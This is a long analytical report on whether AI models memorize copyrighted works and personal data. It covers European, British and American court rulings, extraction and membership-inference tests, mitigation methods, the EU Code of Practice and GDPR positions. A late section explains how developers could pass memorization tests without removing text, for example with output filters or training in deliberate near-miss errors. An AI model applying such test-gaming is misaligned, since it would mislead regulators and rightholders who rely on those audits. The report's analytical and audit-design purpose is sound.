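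The court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the weights because the model contained them in reproducible form. It found that a person could not read them there directly, but that users could perceive them indirectly through the chatbot. Its reasoning is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's, applied to the EU's broader definition of reproduction.

The court also considered OpenAI responsible for the outputs because OpenAI controlled the process that produced them. Meese notes that an operator could lose that control if the user "provoked" the output. Any user might ask for a chorus by its title, but entering several hundred words from a novel, or trying thousands of times to get one passage, might count as provocation. An extraction study could therefore be good evidence that the weights contain a text but poor evidence that the operator is liable for showing it to users.

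The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs, to disclose how far it had used them and the revenue it had earned, and to pay damages. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI has appealed.

### Would the lyrics pass a matched comparison?

The court asked whether a model could have produced the words without having stored them, which resembles an informal matched comparison. A tester could check this by switching off web search and asking the model for the choruses of songs released after its training ended. The model would presumably invent them. If none of several hundred invented choruses came close to its real counterpart, the tester would have a measured basis for ruling out chance as the explanation for a match.

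Long lyrics would almost certainly pass. A title gives the model very little information about a song's third verse, and many other verses would fit the same title. The prompt also supplies far less text than the 50-token openings researchers use.

Short passages are less certain evidence of memorization. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the court for relying on fragments such as a chorus of 25 words, which is shorter than the roughly 37 English words the standard extraction test requires. A song's title can also give away part of its chorus. The title of "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", one of the nine songs, is also the first line of its chorus, so a request for the song by name already contains six of the chorus's words.

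A model's chance of producing a chorus it has never seen depends heavily on how predictable the words are. At the English rate, a 25-word chorus is about 34 tokens. If the model could predict each token with a probability of 80%, it would produce the whole chorus roughly once in 2,000 tries. If the chorus was repetitive enough to raise that probability to 95%, it would do so roughly once in six. Few song lyrics are that predictable, but the court had no measurement of how predictable these nine were. A comparison with new children's songs and birthday songs could have provided one.

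Wyczik asks courts to demand systematic evidence, including on whether the extraction can be repeated, how long the recovered sequences are and what probabilities the model assigns them. These requests are reasonable, and OpenAI could have supplied the probabilities itself. His argument that models are too small to store entire works is weaker, because by his own estimate a model with a billion weights can hold about 450 megabytes, and a typical song lyric takes up one or two kilobytes.

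He also proposes that something should count as a copy only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This rule would exclude passages that take 100,000 attempts to produce. It might not have helped OpenAI in this case, because asking a chatbot for a song's lyrics is a normal way to use it.

### Six melodies in Suno

GEMA sued Suno, a US company whose model generates songs from written instructions, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, Suno accepted that it had trained on them and had obtained them by stream-ripping, which means saving YouTube streams as permanent files. GEMA prompted the model with the title, lyrics and musical style, and called the results "confusingly similar" to the originals.

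Suno answered that its weights reflected only general statistical patterns, and that any likeness came from GEMA's complex and repeated prompting. On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court rejected both arguments. It found that the prompts were simple and open-ended, although GEMA had repeated some of them more than 100 times. It also found that the training data and the model's design had determined the music. Since short prompts could bring out substantial parts of the songs, the court held that versions of the model on German servers contained them in reproducible form.

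The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that, in reaching this result, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Sag's objection is weaker here than it would be against a claim about a whole training set, because the court was considering six songs for which it had seen outputs. The comparison could still mislead a later court into inferring that Suno's model contained every other song in the training data.

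Whether an output came from memory is harder to check for melodies than for lyrics. GEMA's prompts did not contain the notes, but lyrics suggest a rhythm, and a style such as 1970s disco limits the likely tempo, harmony and instruments. Two songs with the same words and style may resemble each other for those reasons alone. In a matched comparison, researchers would give the generator the title, lyrics and style of songs written after its training ended, and listeners unaware of the test's purpose would compare the results with the real songs.

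The comparison would have to use the same number of attempts. If an unfamiliar song had a 1% chance of coming out confusingly similar on any one attempt, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. If GEMA generated 100 versions and picked the closest, a fair control would also pick the closest of 100. If most of the versions resembled the original, selection would hardly matter. A court that wants to exclude coincidence therefore needs all the outputs, including those that don't resemble the original.

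The finding is still plausible because Suno admitted training on the songs and recognisable versions of six well-known melodies are unlikely to be accidents. But an explicit control would be much more useful in a case about a less distinctive tune.

In a judgment that is not final, the court prohibited four acts, which Conventus Law lists as copying the works for training in the United States, reproducing them in the model in Germany, making them available by offering the model, and reproducing and communicating them through the outputs. The court applied US law to the training and rejected fair use. Bristows explains that it distinguished the two San Francisco rulings because nobody in those cases had shown that outputs closely reproduced the training works or harmed their market. Here, the court found substantial similarity and considered Suno's service a substitute for the original music.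 Outputs can prove the similarity, but a finding of substitution also depends on what listeners do.

### Why the mining exception did not help

OpenAI and Suno both relied on Germany's version of the EU exception for text and data mining. In the OpenAI case, the court held that the exception can cover collecting texts and converting them into machine-readable form, but not a reproduction of a work that training leaves in the model, because that copy does not serve to prepare an analysis. The court considered the directive's wording so clear on this point that it rejected a more "technology- and innovation-friendly" reading, and it did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

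The Suno ruling follows the same reasoning. According to Bristows' summary, it limits the exception to reproductions that the analysis requires, which excludes keeping whole works in a model's weights. Suno also lacked lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, so the exception would not have applied even if its model had memorized nothing.

Commentators disagree about how much training the OpenAI ruling permits. Meese reads it as covering the preparation of the data but not the training phase that follows. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads it as confirming that developers may rely on the exception for training, provided the training does not lead to memorization.

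If the exception never covers the training phase, a developer gains nothing by showing that its model memorized little. Whether the exception applies depends on the test result only if it covers training that does not cause memorization. The same training run could then be lawful for one novel and unlawful for another, and the developer would find out only after training. The court did not set a minimum amount or a probability at which stored information becomes a reproduction, since the outputs before it were recognisable lyrics.

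Developers can reduce the risk during training. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a technique that leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the model's training predictions, so that it never learns to predict certain passages in full. A test for exact matches could then find much less memorization, but a court would also want to know about near matches, because a lyric with one wrong word in every line is still recognisable.

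Wyczik suggests another defence for the appeal, based on an optional exception in the EU's 2001 copyright directive for the incidental inclusion of a work in other material. He argues that unintended memorization fits this exception. The Munich court rejected this defence, holding that the larger material must itself be a work, but Wyczik points out that the directive refers to "other material", not to another work. Even if he is right, a developer would still have to show that the inclusion was incidental, which becomes harder once it knows that its product outputs the lyrics of popular songs on request.

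### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

One week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court of England and Wales decided Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, had sued Stability, the developer of the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. During the case, Getty dropped its claims about training in the UK and about infringing outputs. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or distributed.

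The judge held that a model can be an article under UK copyright law even though it is intangible. But she found that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, and she held that a model that does not "store or reproduce" a work is not a copy of it (quoted in Wyczik).

The evidence for this finding was very different from the evidence in Munich. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had required copying Getty's pictures, whatever happened to those copies afterwards. It did not argue that the weights stored the pictures, so the judge had no reason to weigh extraction results for particular photographs. Given that, and the technical evidence about how such models learn, which the parties largely accepted, her finding was the natural one.

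The finding in Getty's case is much weaker as a general statement about image models. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered about a hundred close copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion by concentrating on images that appeared many times in its training data. That is a tiny share of the 350,000 pictures they tried, and possibly none of the copied pictures belonged to Getty. But the result shows that the weights of such a model can hold a particular picture, and a claimant who extracted one of its own photographs would have a different case from Getty's.

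The Suno ruling and the English one both treat the presence of a work in the weights as decisive, though they describe the technology in opposite ways and The Freelance describes them as directly contradictory. The courts reached opposite answers largely because GEMA produced matching outputs, while Getty conceded that its works were not in the weights. In December 2025, the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model must contain a copy to be an infringing copy. If the Court of Appeal decides that it need not, claimants could succeed without evidence of memorization.

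### American rulings that did not depend on the weights

In June 2025, two judges in the same California federal court ruled two days apart on the use of books to train language models. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) notes that each judge found the use highly transformative on the facts before him. Memorization played a different part in each ruling.

In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup assumed for the purpose of the ruling that, as the authors claimed, the models had retained compressed copies of their books and could reproduce them almost word for word. Later claimants therefore cannot cite the ruling as a finding that Claude had memorized the books. He still held that training was fair use, because the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Anthropic used software to filter such output before it reached users.

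The authors therefore lost on training even under the assumption about memorization most favourable to them. Alsup separated what the model retained from what the product supplied, and only what the product supplied could have changed the result. The Munich court, by contrast, treated the copy in the weights as an infringement in itself.

Alsup did rule against Anthropic over a library of books it had downloaded from pirate sites, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The claim concerned how Anthropic acquired and kept the files, so the largest payment in these disputes did not depend on any measurement of the model.

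In Kadrey v Meta, heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, thirteen authors argued among other things that Llama could reproduce passages from their books. Judge Vince Chhabria found that no version of Llama would output more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to bring out memorized text, which he considered too little to matter. He thought training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. But he had to decide "based on the evidence presented by the parties", and these authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books.

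The tests by Cooper and colleagues need not contradict that finding, because a model can have a large part of a book in its weights and still never output 51 consecutive words of it in an ordinary test. They found that 14% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen, lay in passages that Llama 3.1 70B could produce with a probability of at least 0.1%. Their later method put the share at about 31%. But each of those passages is only about 37 words long. If the model has a 1% chance of continuing correctly for one such passage, and the same chance for the next, it will produce both in a row only once in 10,000 tries.

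The 50-word limit measures the longest output, while the 31% figure measures how much of the book the weights retain. The longest output was more relevant for Chhabria, who was considering whether Llama could replace the authors' books. If he had needed to decide whether the weights contained a copy, it would have been a poor measure, because it depends on the prompts and on how many attempts the tester makes.

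The measurements support his view for several other claimants. Cooper and colleagues extracted almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* and only about 1% of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* with standard prompts. They also recovered a complete *Harry Potter* novel from Llama, but that would not have helped these claimants, because J.K. Rowling was not one of them.

Troutman (2025) points out that neither group of authors claimed that the models' outputs were substantially similar to their works. Both rulings therefore leave open a claim backed by better evidence about outputs. The authors in the Meta case have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already ruled differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

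A third dispute shows that memorization may matter little when the purpose of the copying is at issue. Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Thomson Reuters's legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, rejected Ross's fair use defence without asking whether the tool had retained the summaries. The tool returned court opinions to its users and did not generate text. Ross has appealed.

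### No evidence that the articles were used

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice raised the still earlier question of whether the developer had used the works at all. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over articles that had allegedly gone into Gemini's training and answers. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his advisory opinion on 3 November 2026.

He advised the court to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The publisher relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and in his view training is also not an online use.

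The chatbot's answers could not easily have filled this gap. Gemini retrieves web pages while it composes an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If it repeats three sentences from an article it has just retrieved, the retrieved text supplied the words, much as a prompt would. The output may infringe copyright, and Szpunar concluded that it does in some circumstances, but it is not evidence that the model's weights contain the article. Anyone who wants to use a chatbot's answers as evidence of memorization has to test the model without retrieval.

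Szpunar nevertheless discussed training "for the sake of completeness". He considered it generally permissible under the mining exception, as long as the developer had lawful access to the works. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that this condition would rule out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Szpunar's view is more favourable to developers than the narrower reading of the Munich ruling, under which the exception stops before training begins.

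The discussion has limited authority. The Court of Justice often follows its Advocates General but does not have to. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warned that on hypothetical matters he would sometimes give only "a provisional view" that he might refine in later cases. He treated the trained model separately from the copies that developers make before and during training, and the Munich rulings depended on the same distinction. But there is no proof that the articles were in the training data, so the court has no extraction results to assess.

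### Disputes over prompts and outputs

Several pending American cases could produce more detailed findings. The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI included an exhibit that showed ChatGPT copying the newspaper's articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in March to order the newspaper to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it.

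Reading the prompts would show whether they contained any of the copied words. The failed attempts matter more for a claim that ordinary readers receive such text than for a claim about the weights. Getting a hundred copied articles from 200 short requests would suggest that copying is common, while getting a hundred from a million carefully constructed prompts would suggest that it is rare.

Both sides have since asked the judge to decide parts of the litigation without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, concerns the news publishers. A group of authors filed its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) the next day.

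In a separate case that music publishers brought against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because outputs from a request for a song's words, a request for a new song in a similar style and a researcher's extraction test are evidence on different questions.

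### Expert evidence in the Mosaic litigation

A lawsuit in San Francisco may produce an early ruling on how an expert may prove memorization. Five authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over several language models. In their *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), the companies admit that MosaicML trained three of its MPT models on the book section of RedPajama, a public dataset, and fine-tuned one of them, MPT-7B-StoryWriter, on fiction from Books3. They maintain that all of this was fair use.

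The companies deny that the models adjusted their output to come closer to protected expression in the training data. Training does make each actual next token slightly more probable, so the disagreement must be about how close the models came to the authors' wording. A memorization test could help settle that.

The authors' expert used a language model to conclude that another model had memorized their styles and works. The companies objected that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its answers does not make someone an expert (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). In August, the authors replied that he was an expert in training and using language models and that his method easily met a low standard for admissibility (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

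US federal courts admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges may consider whether the method is testable and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. None of these factors is a strict requirement, and an opponent can still challenge admitted evidence at trial.

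The value of the expert's evidence depends largely on what he asked ChatGPT to do. If he asked whether an MPT model had memorized a novel, the answer would be worth very little, because ChatGPT cannot examine another model's weights. If he gave it two texts and asked how similar they were, he was using it as researchers often use language models, and anyone can check the results against human judgements.

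Even then, a similarity score does not establish memorization without a control. The expert could have mixed outputs based on the authors' books with outputs based on books that the MPT models had never seen, without telling ChatGPT which were which. If ChatGPT rated 30% of the first group as close copies and 25% of the second, most of the apparent copying would be ordinary likeness or ChatGPT's error. If the second figure was 1%, the evidence would be strong. The test would also give the court an estimated error rate, one of the factors courts consider under *Daubert*.

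The expert's conclusion about styles must be considered separately, because copyright does not protect a general style. If the expert combined style and wording in one score, a high score could come entirely from style.

The authors may not need a language model as judge to test for memorized wording. MosaicML publicly released the weights of its MPT models, so an expert can compute the probability a model assigns to each passage and compare it with the probabilities for passages from later books by the same authors. StoryWriter is especially relevant because it was trained further on novels. Comparing it with the original MPT-7B would show how much memorization that training added, but not the total, because MPT-7B was also trained on books.

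In one claim, the authors allege that Databricks copied books during the early development of a later model, DBRX, but not for the final training. If so, no test of the released weights could detect that copying, however sensitive the method. Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss the claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, so the authors can still pursue it with development records.

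The parties also dispute evidence of market harm. OpenAI has asked the judge in its own litigation to strike a research paper on "dilution", the theory that machine-written books crowd out human ones, and an expert report based on the paper. The authors' lawyers have notified Breyer of the dispute. He has moved the hearing on the experts and on summary judgment from 30 October to 18 December 2026.

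## Who can run the tests, and what a legal threshold would reward

Outsiders can download the MPT models at issue in the Mosaic lawsuit, but they can't download most commercial models. A rightholder's evidence therefore often depends on how much access the developer allows or a court orders.

### What each test requires

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible through an ordinary chat service? |
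|---|---|---|
| Extraction by prompting | The work, and money for repeated attempts | Yes, though refusals and filters can hide memorized text |
| Generation probability | The work, and the model's probabilities for a text the tester supplies | No |
| Matched comparison | Comparable text the model never saw, tested in the same way | Only by comparing how often the outputs match |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, matched unseen texts and ideally a similar model trained without the work | Not with the methods described below |
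| Retraining without the work | The training data, code and settings, and the cost of a new training run | No |
| Search for the work in the training data | The data or an index of it | No |

A chat service supplies only replies, and sampling many of them is a poor substitute for token probabilities. According to Cooper and colleagues, a reliable near-match estimate can take 100,000 samples per passage. A novel of 100,000 words has about 2,700 separate 50-token passages, so testing all of it could require 270 million replies. Their beam search, which needs token probabilities, would take about as much computation as generating 54,000 replies. Even 100,000 samples per passage would not reliably produce most of the text that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized from *The Da Vinci Code*, because its probability is too low.

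The developer has the weights, the training records and usually the money. A rightholder has the work and may also have unpublished writing from before the end of training, which could serve as a control without the gap in dates that weakens a later book. In a lawsuit, the court can order the developer to let an expert inspect the weights or the data. Even then, the parties may not test the model. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bartz ruling relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of how the model behaved.

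Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies with the act. Researchers without such powers can run the full set of tests only on models such as OLMo 2, whose developers have published both the weights and the training data.

### Membership inference

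Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. It addresses use, which matters where a rightholder has reserved the right to mine a work, and it can work on text that nobody can extract. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text. But a model also predicts simple or formulaic text well if it has never seen it, so better methods subtract the score of a reference model trained without the text:

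$$\text{score}(d)=L_{\text{target}}(d)-L_{\text{reference}}(d)$$

Here $L$ is the average logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the tokens of document $d$. A high score means the target model predicts the document better than the reference model does.

Researchers often summarize a method by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Several early studies of language models reported about 0.8, but they had used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. Other researchers then showed that software that never used the model could separate such groups better than the published methods. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a 2024 study that compared texts from the same source, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, and found results barely above chance. The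 study attributed these results to the size of the training set, which the models processed about once, and to near-duplicates that make the distinction between members and non-members less clear.

Those methods may have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known methods. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had seen each text once, as is common in large training runs. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the method's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it, so neither result can substitute for the other.

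*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, matching members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. Two methods reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest, compares the model's predictions with how much ordinary file-compression software can shrink the text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods shifted by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless method look excellent.

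### One document and a collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, using the developers' data in the original order. They inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The reference was the developers' released model, which was not trained on either document in any pair.

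For documents inserted once, the average probability per token rose by about 2% compared with their partners. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training left a trace. But with a single threshold for all documents and a false-positive rate of 1%, the method identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised it to 31.4%. Short posts from question-and-answer sites were much easier to identify than research papers. Without a reference model, no method identified more than 1.6%.

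These error rates can mislead a court that does not know what share of the tested documents are members. If half are members, and a method catches 3.8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, then about 79% of the documents it flags are members. If only one in twenty tested documents is a member, that figure falls to about 17%.

Repetition makes identification much easier. At a 1% false-positive rate, the basic method caught 6% of research papers with one copy, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. The usual further training that turns a model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place.

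Evidence about a collection is far stronger, because small effects add up over many documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, they needed 14 pairs. Outsiders can obtain the published checkpoint from before this stage of training, but using it as the reference raised the number to 87.

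A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a better position than a novelist with one book, if it has suitable controls. Inserting so many research papers also made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen, and this effect was larger than that of inserting a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, an error that a larger collection would not correct.

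A developer could also weaken the evidence by rewording texts before training. When Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned models on paraphrases, detection of the originals fell sharply. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own for copyright audits. The developer would still have copied the originals to paraphrase them, so its records could prove a use that tests of the model no longer detect.

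### Lowering the score without removing the text

Developers can reduce memorization before, during or after training, and some measures lower a test score while leaving the text in the weights.

Removing duplicates from the training data prevents some memorization, but only if it is done before the model is trained. Even then, a model can memorize a passage from a single remaining copy.

With *differential privacy*, the developer limits how far any one example can move the weights during training and adds random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on what the model can retain from that example. The limit weakens if the data contains many copies of a work, and the method requires more computation and can make the model less capable. Leaving random tokens out of the training predictions requires less computation, but the model may still produce near matches.

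The surest way to remove a work from a finished model is to retrain the model from scratch without the work, copies of it, or long quotations from it. *Unlearning*, which adjusts the existing weights so that the model stops producing certain material, takes much less computation. But a test's failure to extract the text afterwards does not prove that the weights no longer contain it.

In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026), El Zein, Kumar and Henderson leave the model's original weights unchanged and insert a small trainable component just before the step that turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. They train the component to pass on less detailed information, in the hope of removing exact wording while keeping general knowledge of the language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of passages extracted from *Animal Farm* fell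 from 1,506 to 106. An ordinary extra layer in the same place reduced it to 502, so part of the reduction came merely from disturbing the model. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 64.0 to 59.8.

The measured benefit depends heavily on the test. For *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, the component cut the number of extracted passages by 93%, from 15 to 1, when the continuation had to match for 50 tokens. With longer prompts and 20-token continuations, the number fell by 49%, from 320 to 163. Some of those shorter matches may be predictable wording that the model never memorized, which a matched comparison could have shown. El Zein and colleagues state that they show the text is harder to extract, not that it has been removed. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the component and recover the original model.

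Output filters also leave the weights unchanged. They check a reply against protected texts and block or alter it if the match is too close. They can keep copies from reaching users, which mattered in the Bartz ruling, but a developer can't use them to rebut a claim that the model itself is a copy. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter.

### The EU's Code of Practice

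The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They can use a voluntary code to show that they meet this duty. In the copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if they release the model under an open-source licence, to warn users that such uses are prohibited. Rightholders can send complaints to a designated contact.

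The chapter doesn't limit how much text a model may reproduce or specify a test, prompt length or number of attempts. An earlier draft came closer to regulating the model itself. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* quotes a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of a model memorizing protected works so thoroughly that it repeatedly produces infringing outputs. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters reconsidered this because memorization is a technical term with no legal definition. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights, had welcomed the focus on memorization. It had opposed earlier proposals to prevent similar outputs, arguing that they would in effect require filters and endanger fundamental rights.

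The final wording leaves room for a developer to rely mainly on a filter, at least in a product it controls. A signatory could keep the promise about outputs even if its model's weights contained song lyrics, which the Munich court treats as an infringement. The code states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. Later discussions seem to have focused on other parts of the chapter. When signatories met the Commission's AI Office in July 2026, the copyright topics were web crawling and rights reservations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

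### A limit of 1% per work

Suppose a legislature ruled that no more than 1% of any work may be extractable from a model. The table applies that limit to results from Cooper and colleagues and their earlier studies. The first three rows all use OLMo 2 32B and treat a sample of Wikipedia passages as if it were one work. The last row uses Llama 3.1 70B.

| Choice left open by the rule | Result within the limit | Result over the limit |
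|---|---|---|
| Length of the match | 50 tokens: 0.74% | 10 tokens: 7.54% |
| Attempts | One, by greedy decoding: 0.61% | About 3,000, by sampling: 1.42% |
| Near matches | Exact text only: 0.61% | Up to five edits: 1.62% |
| Work | *Sandman Slim*: 0.4% | *1984*: 81.2% |

A developer and a rightholder could each choose reasonable test settings and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The 10-token test would even count some text as memorized when the model was never trained on it, because OLMo 2 also completed about 1.8% of the passages written after its training. A workable rule would have to subtract the model's completion rate on text outside its training data.

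A 1% limit also treats short and long works differently. In a 100,000-word novel, 1% is 1,000 words, enough for a complete scene. In a work shorter than about 3,700 words, a single 50-token match exceeds the limit, so a model would break the rule with almost any song lyric or poem that can be extracted from it. And a model trained on 200,000 books could stay within the limit for each one and still yield as much text as 2,000 complete books.

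The words "any work" make compliance almost impossible to prove. Testing one book on Llama 3.1 70B took about an hour and a half in the study of 200 books, so testing 200,000 would take about 34 years on the same equipment. A regulator could test a random sample instead. If 300 books all passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the collection would fail, which still allows for nearly 2,000 failures. The failures would probably include some of the most famous books, so the regulator would do better to add popular titles to the sample. It would also do better to keep its choice secret until the test, so that the developer could not suppress only those titles.

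Developers' response to a legal threshold would depend on what the regulator tested. If it tested the finished product, adding a filter would be the easiest way to pass. If it tested the weights for exact matches, a developer could train the model to get one word wrong in every passage. A test of the weights that allowed near matches and used long prompts would leave fewer shortcuts and give developers more reason to remove duplicates or limit retention during training, but it would also require access that outsiders rarely have.

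Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, propose that courts examine training decisions instead of setting a limit on outputs. Courts would ask whether a decision substantially increased memorization, much as they ask in product liability cases whether a design choice caused harm. The researchers' example is Pythia, whose training data included some sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times because its compilers considered them high-quality. The compilers had also set aside random passages from each source, so the researchers could compare text used in training with similar text that was not, and estimate how the repetition affected memorization.

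This approach would suit the *New York Times*'s allegation that its articles received extra weight in training. Unlike a fixed limit, it would also give a developer credit for imperfect precautions. But the comparison is possible for Pythia because its training data is public. A court would have to order a commercial developer to disclose both its data and its reasons for weighting the data as it did.

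## Data protection law and whether a model contains personal data

Language models can memorize facts about people as well as passages from books. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data erased.

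These rights apply to training files that name people and to a chatbot's output about them. Regulators have disagreed about whether the model's weights also contain personal data. If they do, a developer may have to find and delete one person's details among billions of numbers, and a company that only runs a copy of the model has duties too. Otherwise, cleaning the training files and filtering the output may be enough. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) observes that data protection laws do not directly specify how to classify information held in a model's parameters, so the answer depends largely on how the authorities interpret those laws.

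### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that language models store no personal data. Software splits text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which carries information about a person. Training records how tokens relate to one another across all the text, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü". The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns. In the authority's view, tokens and the relationships between them do not point to anyone.

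On this view, a person can demand correction or erasure for a chatbot's input and output but not for the model, and a company can store a model without any data protection duties, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

The argument from tokens is too broad because it would apply equally to a novel, yet Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of a *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. The authority also wrote that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that changed specific facts in language models.

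Two of the Hamburg authority's other points are stronger. A model's output can match training data by coincidence, so one correct statement does not prove storage. The Court of Justice also disregards ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought that extraction attacks might be both. It knew of an experiment in which the queries cost only about $200, but replied that this figure left out the expertise, the time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. That comparison matters to a researcher who wants to prove memorization, but someone looking for one person's telephone number can check the result by dialing it.

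Hamburg seems to have given up its position. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that the commissioner expressly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In May 2025, HmbBfDI told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that nobody can currently remove its influence. This does not imply that the weights are personal data, because a text can influence a model without being memorized.

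### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different approach in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* says training data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It doesn't matter that the parameters are only mathematical objects, because information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

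A model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate somebody's voice, can never be anonymous. For any other model trained on personal data, the EDPB wants authorities to decide case by case. The model is anonymous only if two things are insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person the data is about:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only with some probability;
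- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model. Which means are likely depends on cost, time, available technology and who has access, so a model that anyone can download may need to be more resistant to extraction than one that only a company's employees can use.

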